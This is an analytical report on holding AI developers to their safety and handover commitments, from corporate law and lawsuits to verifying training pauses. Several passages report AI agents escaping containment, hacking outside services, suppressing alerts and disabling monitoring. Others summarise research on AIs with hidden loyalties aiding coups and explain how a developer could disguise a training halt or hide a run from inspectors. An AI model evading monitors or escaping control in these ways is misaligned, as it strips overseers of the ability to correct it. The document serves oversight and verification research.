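| Source of authority | Citizens, through elections | Owners, through shares and corporate law |
| Who may amend | Usually a large majority of legislators, sometimes voters too | The board for a policy; the board and shareholders for the certificate |
| Who may sue | People whose rights the government violates | Shareholders, contract partners and people with a specific injury |
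| Who judges | Courts that the government cannot dismiss | Public courts on legal duties; often the company itself on safety promises |
| Exit and voice | Citizens can vote and protest, but leaving means emigrating | Staff and customers can leave easily, but only shareholders vote |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people who can vote | Largely people outside the company |

The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to an organisation that is getting worse, which he called exit (leaving it) and voice (trying to change it from within). Exit is easier from a company than from a country, since an engineer who distrusts her employer can join a rival within weeks. But exit only disciplines a company that needs the people who leave, and it does not protect people outside the company. For example, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested the models that hacked it in July 2026.

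Governments also harm people who cannot vote, such as foreigners and future generations. The mismatch between who can vote and who can be harmed is greater for an AI developer, because a model that helped someone release a dangerous virus would harm people everywhere, and almost none of them would own shares in the company.

### Is a company easier to hand over than a country?

One argument is that corporate handovers should be easier than political ones because companies are subject to the state. A chief executive's authority comes from the law, and a court can declare that it has ended. If he refuses to leave, he has no army to stop the police from removing him, and the bank will take instructions from his successor.

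Delaware has a quick procedure for disputes over who validly holds a corporate office. Under section 225 of its corporation statute, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to decide. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a share, so it could ask the court to confirm that a director it elected is entitled to a seat. If the state reliably enforces the court's ruling, a company handover does not have to be self-enforcing, which removes much of the difficulty with one-way transfers.

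The opposing argument is that corporate handovers are weaker. Those who control a company can often change its rules lawfully, and a court will then enforce the new rules. Most of the people a safety promise protects lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular case. Even a powerful court cannot enforce the promise unless someone with standing sues.

The two arguments are compatible, because the state may have more than enough power to remove a chief executive but never be asked to. The practical questions are who can bring a case and whether the rule they rely on will still exist when they do.

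A law that enforces companies' own promises can encourage them to make weaker ones. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, and risks penalties if it breaks the framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found the framework narrower than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The new framework omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. It also mostly covers models released to outsiders, while the older policy also covers models used inside the company.

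### What shareholders can enforce

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, shareholders in a public benefit corporation can sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit, but only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

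The difference is large for AI developers. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, so a 2% stake would cost about $17 billion. An Anthropic shareholder could qualify to sue with about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million at the offering price of $83. Listing its shares therefore gave many more people the right to sue Anthropic over the balancing duty.

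Shareholders who sue would still have trouble winning. Under section 365, directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board that studied a risk carefully and then chose to release the model would usually meet that standard. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. A shareholder's lawsuit might force directors to consider safety, but it is unlikely to force a handover that the certificate does not already require.

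### OpenAI's agreements with two states

A charity oversees OpenAI, and attorneys general supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. In OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In principle, this answers the objection about standing, although an official elected in a state of about a million people has to speak for everyone else.

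The attorneys general used this position before the restructuring took place. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after Delaware and California intervened. This is the clearest case so far of a state changing who controls an AI developer. Officials have an obvious interest in calling their intervention a success, but their critics partly agree. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charitable mission but also "a substantial improvement" on the original plan.

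The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, has most parts of a checkable commitment. It names the parties, sets several deadlines and sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

It also lists decisions the company cannot make without the Foundation's written approval. These include changing the company's stated mission, selling material assets, issuing more of the special Class N shares that give the Foundation its control, and, with some exceptions, creating other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The notice must include all material facts, and the attorney general can hire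 experts to review it at the Foundation's expense.

The agreement has gaps that matter for a handover:

- The Foundation's board decides whether to give up its Class N shares, and the guarantee of control lasts only while it holds them. The attorney general gets notice of a change of control but no veto, so he would have to persuade a court to stop it.
- The Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint company directors, but the word does not appear before its power to remove them. Other shareholders might therefore be able to remove directors as well.
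- The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, which the agreement identifies by its web address. No copy is attached, so OpenAI and the state could disagree about whether the company may edit the page.

The last gap affects OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. Delaware's terms require the company to use the Charter's principles in pursuing its mission, which suggests that the promise still applies despite Altman's new principles of April 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm this in the annual public report that California requires, and to describe how it has prepared to keep the promise.

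Critics also doubted whether the Foundation would use its powers. In a report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came in 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. He also testified that its requests for more information had delayed other models.

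Kolter testified under oath and was in a position to know, so Weissman's statement is now too strong. But his testimony does not include the length or cost of the delays, and a company that accepts a week's delay from a committee may still fight a cancellation. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also could not determine whether anyone had told the committee about the security failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

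### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, alleging that its leaders had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to order the return of more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Greg Brockman, and undo the restructuring. OpenAI replied that his donations came with no such commitment, that a nonprofit still ran the company, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit arm.

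It was unclear from the start whether there was an enforceable promise. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She found the emails Musk relied on "highly suggestive", but thought it "a toss-up" whether they had created a charitable trust, as reported in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she allowed his main claims against OpenAI to proceed, including breach of charitable trust, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026).

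After a three-week trial, the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and the jurors concluded that he had known about the relevant conduct as early as 2021. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, jurors who found the claim late were to skip the verdict form's question of whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI's win is therefore not evidence that it kept its promise.

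Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for promises meant to last decades. A company can depart from such a promise in small steps, and someone who waits to see whether the steps add up to a breach may lose the right to sue over the early ones. Outsiders should therefore record when each change became public and get legal advice early. The limits exist for good reasons, since memories fade and investors come to rely on the new arrangement.

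Musk's standing was also unusual because, unlike an ordinary person worried about AI, he could point to donations he said he had made for a charitable purpose. He owned a competing developer, and OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a rival. The people with the money and legal position to enforce a developer's promise may often be those who would gain from damaging the developer.

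Musk asked the court for a separate final judgment so he could appeal at once. When Mondaq's commentary appeared, some time after 10 August, the judge had not ruled on the request and Musk had not filed an appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult. Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still before the court, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute.

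### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. No court has yet tested his claims.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of inadequately safeguarding tests of models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI reported to Bonta's office more than 80 cases in which agents escaped the company's control during tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were cases reported by the company, not confirmed cyberattacks.

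The lawsuit has two legal bases. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties.

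The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so their deterrent effect depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter more than either sum.

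OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the lawsuit was first reported.

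Both claims rest on laws that apply to any business in California, so the state could bring similar ones against a developer not controlled by a charity. But the first claim treats a broken safety assurance as deception, not as a promise the court should enforce. A developer that had promised less would be less exposed to that claim, so such lawsuits could lead cautious companies to say less about safety, although the state could still bring the nuisance claim.

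The complaint also suggests that even a state can find it hard to get evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Under the 2025 agreement, senior OpenAI staff were already supposed to be available to his office every quarter and provide timely information about operations. If the allegation is right, neither those meetings nor the subpoenas gave him a full account of the incidents in the four months after the attack.

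These cases support the first argument, about the state's strength, and much of the second, about access to it. Two attorneys general changed OpenAI's structure because a charity owned the business. A donor sued over the same structure and lost because the suit came too late. California filed its latest lawsuit only after the harm had happened. No court in these cases has ordered a developer's leaders to give up control.

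### A court created by a company

A developer could address the lack of standing by creating its own court. The best-known attempt is Meta's Oversight Board, which the company launched in 2019 and which began hearing cases in 2020. The board reviews decisions to remove posts from Meta's platforms or leave them up. Users can appeal to it, so people with no shares in Meta have a right to be heard.

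Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta only has to respond to them. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and say Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are board members, and the count is the board's own. It also gives a small clarification the same weight as a major policy change.

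Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot simply take the money back. It put in $130 million at the start and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust protects the board from punishment for a single unwelcome decision. But the money will eventually run out unless Meta adds more, so a board that wants to continue has some reason not to antagonise the company too much.

In its best-known case, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in May 2021 but found that the company's rules gave no basis for making it indefinite. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that fitted those rules, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The board had made the company follow its own rules, but the company could still change them. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised the changes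 as hasty but could not reverse them.

Meta's Oversight Board also cannot dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, stop a product or order Meta to redesign the system that chooses which posts people see. A single post is worth almost nothing to Meta. Meta's obedience in hundreds of small cases is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer would obey an order to withdraw its most profitable model.

Yoshino and Lemos recommend similar bodies for AI developers, with irrevocable funding, published reasons, and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. They also want standards that a company cannot change for its own convenience, which would address the weakness Meta exposed in 2025. For a handover or a halt, the most useful power would be the narrow one of deciding, at an outsider's request, whether the trigger of a published commitment has occurred. The developer would have to write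 that power into its certificate and give someone outside management the right to sue if the developer ignored the ruling. Otherwise the body could publish a finding but not compel anyone to act on it.

### Handing control to a government

A public authority faces many checks that a developer does not. Citizens elect it, courts can review its decisions and legislators can investigate it. If it controlled a developer, people affected by AI could have a say through their votes, at least in its own country.

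But a government that runs the developer is no longer an independent enforcer. California can sue OpenAI over dangerous tests. It would find it much harder to sue a federal laboratory for the same conduct, because the federal government generally cannot be sued without its consent. A national security project would probably also be secret, so voters might not learn of a violation in time to respond. And if the incumbent government controlled the most powerful AI, losing an election would mean giving up far more power than it does now.

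In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control, but takes no position on whether it should. Her proposals include a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress, whose approval the project would need to train new models or expand their permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously, and the team estimating the size of risks would be separate from the people managing them.

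She also wants plans in case the people running the project use it to take control for themselves. Most of these safeguards resemble what critics ask of private developers: an overseer with real powers, independent evidence and a protected way to object. A state-owned project still needs them. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board its authority through Congress so that the project's leaders could not remove it on their own, although a president with enough support in Congress still could.

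An international body would be less exposed to one government's ambitions, but it would answer to member states, not directly to the people affected. It would also depend on those states to enforce its orders, including against the state where the computers are.

An outsider assessing a promised transfer to a public authority should therefore ask who could remove the new controller and who could see what it does. Useful safeguards include a statute fixing the authority's powers, members whom the head of government cannot dismiss at will, and opposition legislators with access to secret information. Another is a date on which control returns to the developer or requires a new vote. These arrangements can all be public even if the technical work is not.

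### If rulers no longer need people

Constitutional limits ultimately depend on people refusing to help a ruler break them. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, officials may refuse to carry out an illegal order, and a ruler who loses the support of enough of them has to leave. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint. Rulers have always needed many people to seize or keep power. If AI systems could do those people's work and would obey one person, a very small group could take over even an established democracy.

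They describe three routes. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the government or army later buys, such as military robots that pass every security test and then join a coup. Finally, a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design until nobody could resist them.

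The argument also applies inside a company. The employees' threat to resign that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 would have been much weaker if AI had done most of their work. In such a company, neither a chief executive who ignored a handover clause nor a board that dismissed him would need loyal staff. The outcome of their dispute would depend on whose instructions the AI systems followed, so control of passwords and model weights would matter more than it does today.

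One objection is that software cannot arrest anyone. Building robots able to replace an army would take factories, suppliers and probably years, and the people involved would have time to notice and object. This would slow the first route, but the objection is weaker against the others, because someone with a great advantage in hacking or persuasion might gain control of the existing army's leaders instead of replacing its soldiers.

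Rivals could also resist, since no one group can easily overpower the rest if several developers and governments have systems of similar ability. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that such a balance matters, and recommend sharing advanced systems among several parties and buying critical ones from more than one supplier. But the objection depends on that balance, and a single national project, of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse examines, would remove much of it. Wider access, meanwhile, would make dangerous systems easier to steal or misuse.

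Present AI systems may be too unreliable for anyone plotting to seize power with them. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable the monitoring meant to supervise them. But developers are working hard to make AI follow instructions, and if they succeed, AI would be more useful to plotters as well as to everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want rules against using AI to seize power and audits that look for hidden loyalties.

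An AI system trained to refuse illegal orders might restrain a ruler better than people do. Soldiers and officials have often helped leaders stay in office past their terms out of fear, ambition or loyalty, and a well-trained system would have none of these motives. But whoever controls the system's training can change how it behaves. A developer could replace every copy of a model in a single update, whereas a ruler has to win over officers one by one, and any of them may reveal the plan.

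## What counts as a halt, and how a false one could be found

A developer that can update every copy of a model at once can also switch every copy off. It would be harder for outsiders to find out what had stopped, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from the outside as one answering customers' questions.

### Five details that make a halt checkable

To check a halt, an outsider needs to know:

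- The activity that stops, such as training, internal use, release or storage of the weights.
- The systems covered. "Our most capable models" is vague unless the company lists them or sets a threshold.
- The exceptions, such as safety tests or runs below a certain size.
- The duration, with a start date and any planned end date.
- The restart condition, and who decides whether the company has met it.

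A company might announce: "From noon on 1 March, nobody at this company or its subsidiaries will run reinforcement learning on the three models listed below, except in tests that our outside auditor has approved. The halt will last at least 30 days and will not end until the auditor confirms that our monitoring covers every run." An inspector who found such a run on 10 March could ask to see the auditor's approval. If the company had announced only a "pause in training", it could claim the run was a test, not training.

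A fixed duration is easy to check, but the danger may outlast it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued that pacing AI development means allowing "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay. A halt defined by such a standard fits the danger better, but the company itself usually judges when it has met the standard. The example above combines a fixed period with a standard. Outsiders can treat any unapproved run during the 30 days as a breach, and the company still needs the auditor's confirmation to restart after that.

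### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had slowed its training because its models had hacked Hugging Face and, as Fortune reported, four unnamed services in July, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI described several stops of different lengths:

- Immediately after the attack, it stopped running its frontier (most advanced) models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly".
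- It paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.
- It put its largest planned frontier RL run on hold, and had not started it by 18 August.
- It kept a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs paused until they met stricter security requirements.

The widely reported two-week pause was narrow. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as did the Astra work that already met the requirements. The pause would not have covered, for example, reinforcement learning on a model that OpenAI meant to keep for its own researchers.

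OpenAI did not say when the two weeks began and ended, so even an outsider with perfect records of the company's electricity use would not have known which period to examine. The restart condition was also loose. OpenAI wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and it described some of the new requirements in detail, but it set no level of monitoring that had to be in place before RL could resume.

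OpenAI reviewed the stopped jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It did not name who made those decisions or any outsider who confirmed that the training had stopped. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each had a researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Their visit may have overlapped with the pause, but they were there to test the monitoring system as it had existed up to 21 July, not to check whether a training run had ended.

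The same announcement describes a much smaller halt that an auditor could check more easily. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because the rule has a clear trigger and deadline, an auditor with the alarm and job records could calculate how often the teams met the deadline.

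### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a model in training gained limited access to the internet from an environment meant to have none. That date comes from the company's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the incident on 2 September, but this is probably a typing error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as writing that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also gives a start date of 20 September.

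This pause was broader than the one in August. It covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, and OpenAI's statement that it later resumed "internal inference" implies that staff had also stopped using them for at least some work. But to test its repairs before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents, powered by its most cyber-capable models, look for weaknesses in its research environments. So an outsider who saw OpenAI's chips busy in the last week of September could not have concluded from that alone that the company had broken its word.

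OpenAI resumed training on 1 October because it considered its containment strong enough. On 28 September, during the pause, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration it was building towards.

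It is unclear who approved the restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a general account of its process, says the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. That wording leaves open whether either body reviewed this restart. If the committee had to approve each restart and publish its decision, outsiders would at least know whom to question.

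The public knows about both the stop and the restart from OpenAI's own statements. METR and Redwood's visit ended in August, so they could not use it to confirm anything about September. The Straits Times reported that when METR and Redwood published their findings on 22 October, they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they had found.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During those 22 days, twice the length of the pause itself, anyone relying on the company's previous announcement would have thought training was still on hold. A promise to announce a restart within a day would burden a developer very little.

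OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause ended and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that this will continue until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI did not explain what improvements would be enough. If OpenAI reconnects its models next year, outsiders will therefore be unable to tell whether it has met the condition or dropped it.

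### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic stopped some of its own work after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, in incidents reported by Anthropic on 30 July and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and a brief pause in the company's own. Anthropic also paused "higher-risk" RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and the software in which a model attempts them.

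By 31 August the cyber evaluations were running again under new rules. Anthropic also wrote that "the majority of RL has resumed", but it had described pausing only the higher-risk part, so it is hard to tell how much had stopped. Some environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending a better version of a classifier that automatically flags attempts to escape a test. These restart conditions are more specific than OpenAI's, but Anthropic still decides whether it has met them. The independent review it planned with METR was to cover the incidents but not the pause.

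A halt defined by task is especially hard to see from outside, because the same model could train on the same chips before, during and after the pause, with only the list of tasks changing. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, though not training as such. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back only after repairs. An auditor could check a freeze like this easily by comparing copies of the environments from the first and last days.

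| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | RL, for the two-week pause | Training, evaluation and internal use | Cyber evaluations and some RL |
| Systems | Latest models intended for deployment | Most capable models | Unreleased models |
| What continued | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Tests of OpenAI's defences by its own models | Apparently, RL on lower-risk tasks |
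| Duration | Two weeks, without dates; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October | Several weeks; some tasks still on hold on 31 August |
| Restart condition | Stronger environments and wider monitoring | Stronger containment | Detectors in place, or a person's review |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Outsider named as confirming the stop | None | None | None |

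*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the two companies, concludes that neither fully paused and that each stopped the parts of its work it could not trust. It also explains why a product launch during a training halt need not be a breach. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about this time, but the model had probably finished training some time earlier and only needed clearance for release.

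### How a halt could be false

In the simplest false halt, the developer keeps training in secret. It could also move the run to a subsidiary or to rented computers that the announcement did not cover, or call the run something else. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model attempting tasks, so a developer could describe much of that work as an evaluation, keep the scores, and later use them to adjust the weights.

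A developer can also mislead people without breaking its word, by pausing work it had not planned to do. A two-week pause in RL delays nothing if the next run was not due to start for three weeks. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. That may well be true, but outsiders have no earlier schedule to compare with what happened. If developers regularly gave an auditor their plans for the next six months, the auditor could report how much planned work each pause had displaced.

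### What a hidden run would take

Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. This gives inspectors something physical to look for, because chips cost money, draw power and take time to do the work. The time that a run takes is

operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves. If a developer uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, together they perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would then take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

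Suppose the developer promises to stop all such runs but secretly carries one out on 5% of the same capacity, or 5,000 chips. The run takes twenty times as long, about 19 months. During that time an employee might disclose it, an inspector might inspect the room where the chips are, or rivals might release a better model.

Concealment of this kind would achieve little during a short pause, because 5% of the capacity would complete only about 2% of the run in 11 days. In a pause like those of 2026, a developer would gain more by renaming work or leaving it out of the announcement, so outsiders should examine the wording of a short halt before they worry about secret data centres. Hidden runs matter much more in a halt that lasts years.

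Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, which shortens a hidden training run. If the number of operations needed halves every year, and each month of secret training carries a 10% risk of discovery, a developer that waits before starting has a much better chance of finishing unnoticed.

| Start of the hidden run | Operations needed | Time on 5% of capacity | Chance of discovery before it ends |
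|---|---|---|---|
| When the halt begins | 10^26 | 19 months | 86% |
| One year later | 5 × 10^25 | 9.5 months | 63% |
| Two years later | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4.8 months | 39% |
| Three years later | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2.4 months | 22% |

Faster chips would shorten the times further. A limit of 10^26 operations also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. After three years, a developer could reach the capability that the limit was meant to prevent with an eighth of the permitted computing, so it would not need to hide anything.

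One answer is to lower the limit every year, although a lower limit catches more harmless work and requires inspectors to watch smaller groups of chips. Another is to restrict research that improves algorithms. This would slow the decline in the table, but it would be far harder to check than a rule on large runs, which need machines that inspectors can count. A few people with a whiteboard and a modest number of chips can develop a promising idea and carry it to another employer in their heads.

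### Evidence, from the power meter to the interview room

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of how to check such rules. It is a working paper that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, and it draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors have two tasks under these rules. They have to confirm that the computing a developer declares is what the developer claims, and that no large amount of undeclared computing is going on in known or hidden data centres. The second task is the main one if a halt covers everything, but partial halts, like those of 2026, require both.

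Power use is the least intrusive evidence, since a utility meter already records it. If each of the 100,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the site uses 150 megawatts, and a complete shutdown would be obvious. The hidden run would use 7.5 megawatts, which is easy to miss amid the daily rise and fall of customer demand. A meter also cannot show whether the chips that stopped training had moved to serving customers. Satellite images have similar limits, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger methods.

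Network traffic gives some indication of whether chips are training a model or serving customers. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, whereas serving customers sends relatively more traffic in and out of the building. RL produces both patterns, so network totals would be a poor way to check a halt limited to RL.

A chip inventory lists every AI chip a developer owns or rents, with its serial number and location. Inspectors can compare the list with the manufacturer's sales records and count chips on site. From this they can work out how much computing the developer could do, and so how large a hidden run could be, but not what the chips are doing. The inventory can also miss chips bought through a shell company or falsely reported as broken.

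Workload logs record which job ran on which chips and when. Inspectors could use them to answer most questions about a partial halt, but the developer writes the logs and could falsify them. To make later tampering detectable, the developer can publish a fingerprint of each day's log, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so that editing the file changes the code. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the log was accurate or complete when it was written.

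Gaps in monitoring can arise without any intention to deceive. METR's review estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The estimate measured agents' activity rather than computing power, and OpenAI was expanding the system at the time. But a log with gaps of 6% to 25% could not rule out a hidden run on 5% of the chips.

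Inspectors can test whether the logs are true by re-running samples of the declared work. The developer saves the state of its model at regular intervals, with a record of the data and settings. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation on machines they trust, and see whether they get the same result. If 5% of the declared intervals are false, sixty random checks have about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of missing all of them. If a 29-day run consists of 10,000 intervals of about four minutes each, repeating sixty of them takes 0.6% of the original computing.

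This is efficient, but it tests only declared work. Inspectors also need to know whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose attaching sensors, such as power meters, to estimate the chips' total work. Knowing how efficiently a given job should run is still an open problem. If the developer in the example declared 40% utilisation but achieved 42%, the unreported two percentage points would equal 5% of its declared output, enough for the same 19-month hidden run without any undeclared chips.

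Secure hardware could report directly on what chips are doing. For ordinary security, companies already use some chips that start only with approved software and protect data while processing it. Similar features could record traces of a chip's work for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But inspectors would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and a developer might have to replace older, insecure chips.

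A separate device attached to existing chips could intercept the data they exchange and compare it with the declared work. One family of designs is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Both sides could inspect the device before installation, so neither would have to trust a chip maker completely. The strongest versions, however, need redesigned hardware around the chip. Hardware that can report a violation could also be built to stop the chip, which would help to enforce a halt but would give great power to whoever controlled it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

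Inspections and interviews intrude on people more than other methods do. An inspector can arrive without notice, choose a row of machines and ask the engineers what it is running. Staff would have to keep a hidden run going for many months, and any of them could reveal it in an interview or through a protected channel for whistleblowers. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. The rules should also cover refusal to cooperate, which can itself count against a state in nuclear inspections. A developer could likewise agree that turning an inspector away is a breach, even if the building turns out to hide nothing.

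### What is ready and what is not

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, according to Baker and colleagues. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and governments have long experience of both, but it is uncertain how much they would catch. The methods that rely on chips and attached devices could probably be evaded until researchers and manufacturers make substantial progress. The missing pieces include network devices that all sides have vetted, small clusters that both sides can trust, tamper-proof enclosures, and tests for data or code designed to fool a re-run.

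The paper describes a plausible way to address every obstacle it identifies, and it argues that several partly independent methods would cover each other's weak points. This justifies more research, but plausible designs often fail when skilled attackers try to defeat them, and many of these have never been tested that way. Success would also settle only the technical question, because proof that a developer stayed below a limit on operations does not show that the limit was in the right place.

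### One willing company or two rival states

Baker and colleagues consider a very hard case, in which states must be able to catch another state that is determined to cheat. That state can order its power company to falsify readings, threaten engineers who talk, and build a data centre inside a military base. It may also refuse inspections because they could expose its models to theft. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on the other side's chips or records, so verification depends heavily on hardware that does not exist yet.

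A company that wants the public to believe it has halted has much easier options. It can give an auditor the electricity bills, chip purchase records, cloud invoices and job records it already keeps, and let embedded evaluators compare them with what staff are doing. Its suppliers hold their own copies and are not obliged to lie for it. An employee can report a false halt to a regulator or a court without fleeing the country. The unsolved technical problems therefore do not explain why no outsider confirmed the pauses of 2026.

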